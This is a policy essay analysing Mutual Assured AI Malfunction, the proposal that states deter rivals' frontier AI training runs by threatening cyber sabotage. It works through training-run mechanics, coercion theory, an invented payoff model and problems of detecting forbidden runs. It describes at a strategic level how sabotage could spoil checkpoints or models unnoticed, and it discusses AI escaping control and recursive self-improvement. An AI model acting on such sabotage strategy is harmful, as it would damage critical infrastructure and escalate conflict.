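# Can threats of cyber sabotage stop states from training frontier AI?

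## What threatening a training run means

Sabotage deterrence is the idea that one state can keep another from building a dangerously powerful AI system by threatening to damage the project. The damage would come mainly from cyberattacks, with bombs and missiles in reserve. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

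Discussions of sabotage usually focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and on attacking the training run that produces such a model. Suppose state A fears state B's AI project. A can tell B not to start a training run, tell B to stop one already under way, or sabotage the run without warning. A's hackers might prepare the same code for all three, but A needs different things from B in each case, and most of the trouble with sabotage threats comes from confusing these cases.

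### Inside a training run

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers. Computers run the model on a batch of text, measure how far off its predictions were, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with the next batch. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier run takes about 10^26 calculations and covers a significant share of all the text on the internet.

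Developers now spread this work over hundreds of thousands of specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). The research group Epoch AI measures a data centre's computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. In late May 2026 the largest AI site, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. The computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024.

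How long A has to act depends on some simple arithmetic. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10^26 operations on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak. The run then takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or nearly five months. On Prometheus at its May 2026 size, the same run would be over in 19 days. Developers mostly spend the extra speed on bigger models, so frontier runs have stayed long. The original GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI reckons that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. A threat against a frontier run under way therefore has somewhere between a few weeks and nine months to work. Against a smaller run it may have almost no time at all: Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest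 data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could get through 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month.

The final run is also only the last stage of a longer project. Companies use far more computing power on experiments and failed attempts than on the final run. Ostrovsky reports estimates for three developers, including OpenAI, that put final training at less than a quarter of research and development compute. B can therefore obey an order not to start the final run and still continue most of its AI research.

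All of this happens in buildings that are hard to overlook. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cost about $32 billion to build and equip. One standard rack, a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant runs over plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which is cooled by large outdoor chillers that are visible to satellites. Diesel generators usually provide backup power. About 3,000 workers were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and Epoch AI points out that a workforce of that size, drawn from several organisations, is hard to vet. A smaller group of engineers keeps a run going and has far more access to the systems it depends on.

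The GPUs in a training cluster work in lockstep, and *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training runs, notes that one failed GPU can halt the entire job. Breakdowns are common. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, estimates that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs has a 91% chance of a breakdown in any three-hour period, counting GPU failures alone. Operators therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training. After a failure, they isolate the faulty part, rebuild the network connections among the chips, and resume from the last checkpoint, losing only the work done since. Saving too often slows training, according to *All is Not Lost* (2025), so operators choose an interval that balances lost speed against lost work.

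Crashing the run would do A little good by itself, because B's engineers recover from crashes every day. To matter, sabotage has to damage the checkpoints as well, or damage equipment that takes time to replace, or spoil the model without anyone noticing. A also has to act before the run finishes. After that, the weights are a file that B can copy and store anywhere, so wrecking the data centre no longer takes the model away.

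### Access, exploit, effect

To do any of this by computer, A first needs access, which means a way to get into B's systems and stay there. A can get in over a network, through a supplier or through an insider. A then needs an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a flaw in B's software or hardware to gain unauthorized control. The most prized exploits use zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to anyone who could fix them. The effect is what A does with that control, such as copying files, stopping machines, corrupting data or damaging equipment.

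Miguel Alberto Gomez, in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*, sorts cyber operations by their intent. Disruptive operations, such as flooding a website with traffic, are easy to mount, but the victim soon contains them. Espionage secretly extracts information. Degradative operations damage or destroy systems, and Gomez thinks these suit coercion best, at least in theory. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Espionage and degradation use much the same tools, so if B finds A's code in its cluster, it cannot easily tell whether A was spying or preparing to cause damage.

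Access is also easy to lose. An air force that announces a raid still has its bombers, but a state that reveals a cyberattack in advance may lose the access it depends on, as *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) observes. This is a bigger problem for a state that wants to threaten sabotage than for one that plans to carry it out in secret, because a threat has to be communicated to its target.

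### Deterring, compelling and simply breaking

Most of the vocabulary here comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, which opens by distinguishing brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, and its success depends only on the attacker's strength. Coercion works through the other side's choices. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling lists disabling an enemy among the things a country can do "forcibly", with no appeal to what the enemy wants.

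If A breaks B's training run without saying anything, A is using brute force. A needs access to B's systems, an exploit and an effect on the run, but it needs nothing from B. B does not have to know what A wanted, or even that A was there. It is better for A if B's engineers blame the failure on a bad batch of chips.

If A wants B to *decide* something, more conditions apply, and Lonergan and Poznansky set out the usual ones. A has to make clear what it wants and what it will do otherwise. B has to believe that A can carry out the threat and will, which is credibility. B also has to expect to lose more by defying A than it would gain. Finally, B has to believe that A will spare it if it gives in, which is assurance. People tend to forget assurance. "One more step and I shoot" is a threat only because it implies that A will not shoot if B stands still. If B expects A to sabotage its AI work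 whatever B does, it may as well go ahead and train quickly.

Success looks different too. Brute force succeeds when A uses it. A threat succeeds best when A never has to.

The two forms of coercion are deterrence and compellence, a word Schelling coined in *The Art of Commitment*. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Compellence is a threat, or some limited harm, meant to make them do something or stop what they are doing. Telling B not to start a training run is deterrence, in which A makes its preparations, announces them and waits for B to act. Telling B to stop a run is compellence, which requires A to act first. Schelling wrote that deterring someone from *continuing* what they are already doing has "some of the character of a compellent threat".

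A compellent threat needs a deadline, and for a training run it must fall before the weights are finished, because compliance after that is worthless. A also has to decide whether to demand that B pause, delete its checkpoints or dismantle the cluster. Often A has to start harming B and continue until B gives way, so the harm must be something A can both sustain and stop. B's compliance is also conspicuous, because a state that halts a run halfway has visibly backed down, while one that never started a run can say it never meant to. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) cites a review of five empirical studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes, who concluded that compellence works only about 35% of the time.

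A would therefore do better to make its threat before the training run starts, when it only has to deter B. But AI research has no clear starting point. B's chips run experiments all year, and B can say, perhaps honestly, that the forbidden run has not begun. By the time A is sure that it has, A has to compel B to stop.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is between denial and punishment. Denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, and punishment does so by threatening harm beyond the action itself. The distinction goes back to the strategist Glenn Snyder, whose theory Yamashita applies to NATO in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A threatens denial if it promises to ruin every large run that B attempts, and punishment if it promises to attack B's banks. The two can overlap, since ruining the chips and cooling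 plant at a site like Abilene would stop a run and also cost B billions of dollars. But they fail for different reasons. Denial requires effective sabotage, so if B expects to recover within a week, it has little reason to hold back. Punishment has to outweigh what B expects to gain, and if B expects lasting supremacy over every other state, it is hard to see what threat short of war would be enough.

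### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that A will act if B tries to build a highly capable AI, because A's own survival is at stake. If B loses control of the AI, the disaster may spread beyond B's borders. If B keeps control, it may gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would bring anything so complete.) Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also assume that sabotage is relatively easy, because AI projects depend on large, exposed facilities and run on software that skilled attackers can break into.

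The three authors conclude from this that any state making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project. They say this mutual vulnerability largely exists already, and that governments have to recognise it and then keep it stable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists some ways to do that: clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

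A threat of sabotage works only if the threatened state believes it is vulnerable. Both states may well be vulnerable already, but that doesn't mean either one believes it. In the Cold War, each side could roughly count the other's missiles. B's vulnerability to a cyberattack, however, consists partly of flaws that B doesn't know it has, and if A points them out, B will fix them.

The proposal also has an escalation ladder with five steps. The first is espionage, to find out what the rival is doing. The second is covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run. The third is overt cyberattacks on the data centre or its power and cooling. The fourth is kinetic strikes (physical attacks on the facilities), and the last is wider hostilities that reach well beyond AI.

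In Schelling's terms, that ladder includes several strategies. Spying does no harm by itself, but every later step relies on it. Covert sabotage is brute force as long as B mistakes it for bad luck. An overt attack can compel B, because B sees it and can expect more. Threats against assets unrelated to AI are punishment. Accounts of MAIM differ on which of these would stop a rival. In the literature review *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney interprets the MAIM paper as a forecast that states will forcibly stop their rivals, while the Center for AI Safety newsletter suggests that the threat alone could be enough. These are separate claims, because A might be very good at breaking training runs and still never dissuade B from starting one, or might dissuade B with a convincing bluff.

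The name is a play on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still hit back with devastating effect. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM and MAD work differently, which seems right about the basic mechanism. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, which comes after the forbidden act and does not have to undo it. Schelling noted that a hundred million deaths would be "useless in stopping the Soviet attack". MAIM instead relies on pre-emption. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states would "preemptively sabotage" projects they saw as imminent threats to their survival. That makes MAIM mostly a threat of denial, with a time limit that MAD did not have, because the sabotage has to land before B finishes. If A notices too late,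 or its exploit fails when used, A may face a rival it can no longer threaten with anything.

The main critics are Wildeford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*), Jason Ross Arnold and analysts at the RAND Corporation. Between them, they doubt that A could see the red line being crossed, that the sabotage would achieve enough, and that the stand-off would stay stable. Few on either side dispute that a capable state could do some damage to a rival's AI project. They disagree about whether the prospect of cyber sabotage could lead B not to start a training run, or to stop one, when B believes that finishing it might decide its future. That question has to be settled before anyone relies on such threats.

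## When a threatened state would rather stop

Suppose state B thinks state A will probably notice the forbidden training run, will probably carry out its threat, and has hackers good enough to do damage. B may still go ahead, because it has reason to stop only if it expects going ahead to leave it worse off than stopping. Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is for A to make stopping the better choice.

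### The target's arithmetic

The model below is an invented illustration, not a result from the literature. It needs the letter *A* for a cost, so state A becomes "the threatener" and state B "the target" from here on. The quantities are:

- *V*, what the target gains by finishing the run, after paying for it
- *R*, the resources the target puts into the run and loses if sabotage succeeds
- *H*, the harm the threatener does outside the project, for instance to banks or power grids
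- *A*, the expected cost of stopping while the rival cheats and carries on
- *d*, the chance that the threatener detects the run
- *w*, the chance that it then attacks
- *e*, the chance that the attack ruins the run

If the target goes ahead and nobody interferes, it gains *V*. If sabotage succeeds, it ends up with a loss of *R* instead, which is a drop of *V* + *R*. An attack also brings the harm *H*, whether or not the run survives. Stopping costs the target *A*. The target therefore does better to stop only if

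*d* × *w* × (*e* × (*V* + *R*) + *H*) > *V* + *A*.

Start with pure denial, where *H* is zero and the threatener attacks nothing but the project.

| *d*, *w*, *e* | Chance of losing the run | The target stops only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 100% | *R* > *A* |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 73% | *R* > 0.37*V* + 1.37*A* |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 20% | *R* > 4*V* + 5*A* |

With the chances in the bottom row, the target would rather stop only if it is staking more than four times what it hopes to gain. No government that expects a training run to bring it supremacy will think the run costs four times what supremacy is worth. A cyberattack that ruins a model but leaves the chips intact would also destroy far less than the cost of a data centre. The chances are made up but plausible, because satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, checkpoints limit the damage, and a government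 may hesitate to attack a nuclear power's leading companies.

The model leaves a lot out. It has only one round, so the target can't try again and the threatener can't run out of exploits. It also assumes that the target cares only about averages. Most importantly, it assumes that successful sabotage destroys all of *V*, which favors the threatener. A target that restarts from a checkpoint a month later loses only a month. If sabotage destroyed only half of *V*, then even a threatener certain to detect the run, attack and succeed would need *R* to exceed 0.5*V* + *A*.

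One simplification in the model may make threats look weaker than they are. The model subtracts *A* only when the target stops, although a target whose run is wrecked may fall just as far behind. If the target expects that, the three thresholds fall to zero, 0.37(*V* + *A*) and 4(*V* + *A*). This helps a very reliable threat considerably but does little for an unreliable one.

### Stopping can cost as much as sabotage

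The objection in the top row of the table comes from three RAND analysts, who raised it within days of the MAIM paper. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that even a credible threat might not deter a rival. They wrote, in a line that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way.

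In the model, if sabotage is certain to succeed, the target ends up without the AI whether it stops or tries, so its choice depends only on *R* and *A*, not *V*. The target may as well try if it has little to lose or doesn't trust its rival to hold back. Real sabotage is never certain to succeed, so trying also offers a chance of getting the AI.

Karl Mueller, one of the three, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that denial deters a state only if trying means losing a lot. Otherwise the state has little reason not to try, even when it will very probably fail. Mueller is discussing states that might attack AI projects, but the principle applies equally to states that build them. A failed training run wastes money and time, whereas almost everything in conventional war is expensive and a failed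 invasion also kills the invader's soldiers.

The threat becomes less persuasive as the run proceeds. The target can't recover money it has already spent, so stopping saves only what it has yet to spend. In the middle row of the table, where *R* is half of *V* and *A* is zero, the target does better not to start the run. Once it has spent about a fifth of *R*, however, it does better to carry on, even though the threat is as reliable as before. This is another reason why compellence is harder than deterrence. The example assumes that stopping means giving up the work done so far. A demand that let the target keep its checkpoints would be easier to accept.

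The target might also respond by speeding up. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay, Mazarr, another of the three RAND authors, worries that a state that reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything) before it is attacked could then stop its rival from attacking at all. If the target thinks it can get there in time, a threat of sabotage gives it a reason to hurry.

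### From denial to punishment

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, thinks weak denial would push the threatener towards punishment. He expects sabotage of the project itself to cause delay and extra cost rather than failure. Delay does little to deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance or trying to avoid being dominated. So a threatener that wants to be taken seriously also has to threaten attacks on assets unrelated to AI, and perhaps general hostilities.

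In the bottom row, if *R* is half of *V* and *A* is zero, so that the target doesn't fear cheating at all, the harm *H* must exceed 1.75*V*, nearly twice the benefit of winning the AI race. If the target does fear cheating, and *A* is as large as *V*, *H* must exceed 4.25*V*. Better hackers help less than one might hope. Even if sabotage never fails and *A* is again zero, *H* must exceed *V*, because the target still sees a 60% chance that no attack will come.

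Raising *H* also lowers *w*, because the more terrible the threatened harm, the less likely the target is to believe that the threatener will carry it out and accept the retaliation. If *w* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as a result, the harm required in the first of these cases rises from 1.75*V* to 4.25*V*, and a threat that large may be even less believable. Abecassis notes, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence, that analysts often consider credible denial more stable and less likely to escalate than punishment. A threatener that has to fall back on punishment loses that advantage.

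Abecassis gives a second argument for the same conclusion. The MAIM paper suggests that threats of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. But a state can't reliably punish activity that it can't detect without those inspections. To secure inspections, it would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets outside AI, and the target would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

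### Influencing a run without stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Even if a rival will race at all costs, they say, threats can still steer it towards safer methods, force it to spend money on protection, and reveal its intentions.

The point about methods is the best of these. Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially dangerous techniques, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and build their own successors. The target could then choose a permitted training run instead of having to choose between a forbidden one and none.

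Even a weak threat might then work. Suppose the chances are those in the bottom row of the table, *R* is half of *V*, and there is no outside harm. Going ahead with the forbidden method is worth 0.7*V* on average, which is far better than stopping. But the target would do even better by switching to any permitted method worth more than 0.7*V*, and it would also avoid most of *A* because it stays in the race.

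The steering argument faces two difficulties. The threatener has to tell from outside which method the target is using, and the permitted method has to be nearly as good as the forbidden one. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that achieved recursion could leap far ahead of its rivals. If they are right, no permitted method comes close to 70% of the value, and the target has little reason to switch. The argument works best if recursion is dangerous but would not give a state a decisive lead.

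When a threat makes a rival protect itself, guards and isolated networks take money and time from its research. But that protection also lowers *e*, so the next threat is weaker.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate will have confirmed that it is belligerent. Hardening probably isn't such clear evidence. Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it first, and a state might also harden its data centres against ordinary thieves. A threatening state that treated all of this as proof of hostility would badly misjudge some of its rivals.

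### How large is the prize?

Everything above depends on *V* and *A*, which are beliefs about a technology nobody has built yet. They tend to rise together, because a state that thinks winning would make it dominant usually also thinks that losing would leave it subjugated.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models an extreme case, a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, in which the state that comes second gets approximately nothing. Tan also finds that the danger of the AI escaping human control and ruining everyone doesn't make states stop. The ruin would hit a state whether it or its rival built the AI, so the danger doesn't affect the state's decision about whether to wait.

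The same thing happens in the simpler model above. If the target is sure that its rival will build the system anyway, and the risk of a shared catastrophe is the same whoever builds it, that risk lowers *V* and raises *A* by equal amounts, so their sum doesn't change. But sabotage would now take away a smaller *V*, so the target is slightly harder to deter.

That conclusion relies on the rival carrying on regardless. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of moving first, because each state does better by holding back as long as the other does. So fear of catastrophe can make a target willing to stop, provided it believes its rival will stop too.

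In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state would gain much less from AGI than this suggests, because AGI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. A state facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle warheads into its enemy's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon sees no reason why an AGI-driven boom should change that.

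If the target's leaders agree with Fearon, *V* and *A* both shrink, and the loss of a training run matters more in their decision. But a threatener that agrees with Fearon has less reason to attack, so *w* also falls. Fearon's view therefore makes sabotage threats more effective only if the target holds it and thinks the threatener doesn't.

### Conditions and odds

Abecassis sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work, and most of them correspond to something in the model.

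| Condition | Where it enters the target's decision |
|---|---|
| The target can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Whether compliance protects the threatener |
| The threatener can monitor the red line | *d* |
| The threatener can communicate the red line clearly | Whether the target knows which runs are risky |
| The threatener's capability is credible | *e* |
| The threatener's will is credible | *w* |
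| The threat outweighs what the target would gain | The whole inequality |
| The target responds enough to costs and benefits | Whether the target decides in this way at all |

The last condition does not require perfect rationality. MIRI notes in its essay that states are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter a government even when going ahead is the better choice on average. This is the essay's most encouraging point for supporters of MAIM. But fear of losing the race can also make leaders reckless, and where private firms do the work, a government may leave them alone because it fears that interfering would lose it the lead.

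Assurance is missing from the list. Abecassis mentions it only at the end, as something future research might combine with threats.

Delaney estimates probabilities for a case in which China makes the threat and the United States is the target. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252).

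Delaney multiplies the probabilities "taking these three premises as largely independent". They aren't, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, as Delaney notes elsewhere in the essay. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. But the final 60% may describe the United States in general, when it should assume that China has already chosen to attack.

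An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the United States is equally likely to be cautious, backing down 90% of the time, or stubborn, backing down 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Suppose China can partly tell which it is facing, and attacks a cautious United States 80% of the time and a stubborn one 40% of the time, which also averages 60%. The total then rises from 25% to 29%.

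The link could also be negative. If the stakes look enormous to both countries, China is more likely to attack and the United States is less likely to yield. Swapping the numbers to reflect this lowers the total to 21%. Both corrections are small. Moving each of Delaney's three guesses up or down by ten points changes the total much more, to anywhere from 15% to 39%.

A bigger problem is that the 25% doesn't count cases in which the threat alone works. Delaney's second premise requires attacks that delay American AI. If the threat frightened the United States out of ever starting to race, that premise would be false, even though this would be the policy's greatest possible success. Delaney recognises that the United States might choose not to race visibly if it expected to be attacked and then to give in, but the multiplication leaves that case out. The estimate is closer to the odds of successful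 compellence once sabotage is under way than to the odds that a threat alone would work.

### Why compliance may not look safe

If the target complies, it has reason to fear that the threatener will sabotage it anyway or use the pause to get ahead.

A threatener must threaten greater harm if the target fears sabotage even after stopping. In the earlier case, *H* had to exceed 1.75*V*. If the target sees a one-in-five chance that the threatener will inflict *H* even if the target stops, the required *H* doubles to 3.5*V*, because only the added risk from continuing gives the target a reason to stop.

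A state may fear that giving in won't end the threat, and this fear is hard to remove when the threat is cyber sabotage. The state can see troops withdraw from a border, but it has no good way to check that hackers have left its networks, since it may never have found them. Giving in also shows that threats work on it, which may invite more of them.

The political scientist Reid Pauly calls the underlying difficulty the assurance dilemma. The steps a state takes to make its threats believable tend to make its promises to spare a state that complies less believable. A state that boasts of its access to a target's systems, practises attacks and describes AI dominance as a mortal danger will seem quite willing to attack, but also unlikely to stop at one demand. Mueller, who cites Pauly in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments can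 always find words or actions that confirm their suspicions.

*A* measures the fear that the threatener will get ahead. This fear is an example of what Fearon, in a 1995 article on the causes of war, called a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise not to abuse its strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is stronger. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still can. Better information doesn't solve the problem, because even a state that sincerely means its promise today could break it after becoming stronger.

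*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) offers the fullest treatment of this problem for AI. It considers the reverse of a sabotage bargain, in which the United States leads in AI and wants to show its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them, so that they will not attack. But if the target of a sabotage threat stops training and the threatener continues, the threatener becomes the leader and has to make the same kind of promise.

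The promise is hard to believe for two reasons. The leading state may become so powerful that penalties that look serious today become trivial, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders take over or because power itself tempts it, which they call the type shift problem.

In their formal model of the power shift problem, an aggressive leader gains *V*<sub>D</sub> by dominating its rival and incurs a penalty *m* for breaking its word. It keeps its word only if *m* is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, especially if the winner no longer needs anyone's good opinion.

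Spending money up front doesn't help a state show good faith, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals from acting until it has won. Later payments that the state must make whatever it does fail for the same reason. A payment that the state gets back by behaving well might work.

The United States could adopt some of their proposals soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint, or require the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Such rules need careful drafting. One past war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation lasting more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might take much less time.

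Their stronger proposals are much more speculative:

- **Escrow.** The leader houses many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. If it breaks its promise, the host seizes or destroys them.
- **Active shields.** The leader builds weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or only outside certain areas.
- **Automatic degradation.** A mechanism locks or destroys some of the leader's own key assets, for instance by cutting power to military data centres, if it detects that the leader has struck first.

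Escrow looks the most useful for a sabotage bargain, because chips held abroad would give the complying state collateral while it waited. But a state with overwhelming AI might take its chips back by force, and it might have other chips that nobody knows about. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today.

They are more hopeful when the target doubts that AI can bring total dominance, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader would use it to destroy others. Each doubt lowers *A*. If the target thinks each of the three has an even chance of being true, *A* is only an eighth of the loss it would suffer if all of them were. But with the chances in the middle row of the earlier table and *R* at half of *V*, the target still stops only if *A* is below about 0.09*V*, so the full loss would have to be less than three-quarters of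 *V*. Most governments would surely rate their own destruction as worse than that.

The threatener can reduce *A* more directly by stopping as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that mutual deterrence slows both sides, so neither gains on the other. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack American AI projects would probably accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown. Rewards could also help. Mueller suggests joint development or technology exchanges, with benefits that are continuous and conditional so that each side always has something to lose by cheating.

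Mazarr would go further and replace the threats with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress, while conceding that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The same distrust makes a mutual slowdown difficult. The threatened state will accept one only if it can tell that the state threatening it has slowed down too, which is at least as hard as it is for the threatening state to tell what its target is training.

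## Detecting that a forbidden training run is under way

A threat of sabotage needs a red line, an act that the threatener says will trigger its response. The target has to know what the act is to avoid it, and the threatener has to notice when it happens. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence had a very clear line, since a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can see it coming in time to react. Nothing in AI development stands out like that, because companies train models all year and each is usually somewhat better than the last.

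### Where to draw the line

The size of a data centre is the easiest thing to watch. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier sites are so big and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. A foreign intelligence service with satellite images could follow such a site from the first earthworks. Wildeford and Delaney are less confident, because future projects might use concealed sites or spread one training run over many places. Even when a site is in full view, it is hard to tell what it is used for. The same building can be used to train a forbidden model or to run chatbots for paying customers, and a state that already has a large enough site doesn't need to build anything.

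A limit on the amount of computation in one run comes closer to what the threatener fears. Suppose the limit is 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's training run. Meta could reach that in 19 days by using every chip at its Prometheus site, or in five months by using about an eighth of them while the rest served customers. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips the site has can estimate the most computation it could have done, but not how Meta divided the work. To learn that, the threatener needs an informant or access to the site's records, which it might not get until a few weeks into the run or after it ends.

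The threatener cares most about what the finished model can do. Outsiders can measure that fairly well once a model is public. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, for example, finds that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. But companies also have stronger unreleased models, as Wildeford notes in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). By the time a public test shows a forbidden capability, it is too late for sabotage. The target may not foresee the capability either. In MIRI's essay, Abecassis observes that developers haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. A company could therefore exceed a capability limit while trying to obey it.

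During training, developers can measure pretraining loss, which shows how badly a raw model predicts text and falls as models improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A foreign government would also have to take the company's word for the figure or steal it.

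MAIM's supporters prefer to draw the line at fully automated AI research, the "intelligence recursion" of the previous section. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing such research, and expects that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. But a company could begin it without adding any buildings or chips. The change would be in who plans and runs the experiments, which an outsider could learn only from internal records or staff. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that finding out takes evidence from inside the companies. Abecassis adds that fully automated research is about the latest point at which anyone could react.

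### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies had on comparable work. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold wants intelligence services to track algorithms, talent and energy as well, but a new algorithm may be a few pages of code, which only a spy or a leak would reveal.

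A company might also make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understand what has happened. Arnold cites Bostrom's "fast takeoff", which would last minutes, hours or days, as the extreme case. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

The work is also spread across many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, plus several in Europe, many of them working at more than one site. Chinese spies probably have the easier job, because security at Western companies is lax. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models openly. This dispersal seems to be less of an obstacle to detecting the largest training runs, which only a few sites can host, than to detecting the research behind them.

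Spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too, and the rival has good reason to respond with secrecy and false information. Arnold doubts that either country would tolerate such spying for the sake of stability, as the Cold War powers partly did.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help a state that has threatened sabotage decide whether to attack this month.

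### A false alarm and a missed warning

Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips to prepare a nationwide cloud computing service. American analysts see the stockpile and wrongly conclude that China is racing ahead, so the United States sabotages the project and China retaliates.

Most alarms could be false even if American intelligence were fairly accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 20 large computing projects, one of which is a forbidden training run. American intelligence flags a forbidden run 80% of the time and an innocent project 10% of the time. On average, it would flag 0.8 forbidden runs and 1.9 innocent projects, so about 70% of its alarms would be false.

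The Americans could ask for stronger evidence. Suppose they then flag only 1% of innocent projects but also only 40% of forbidden runs. About a third of their alarms are still false, and they now miss most forbidden runs. The threat also gets weaker, because a Chinese project gains less safety by obeying the red line. Under the looser standard, obeying cuts its chance of being flagged from 80% to 10%, a drop of 70 percentage points. Under the stricter one, the chance falls from 40% to 1%, a drop of only 39 points.

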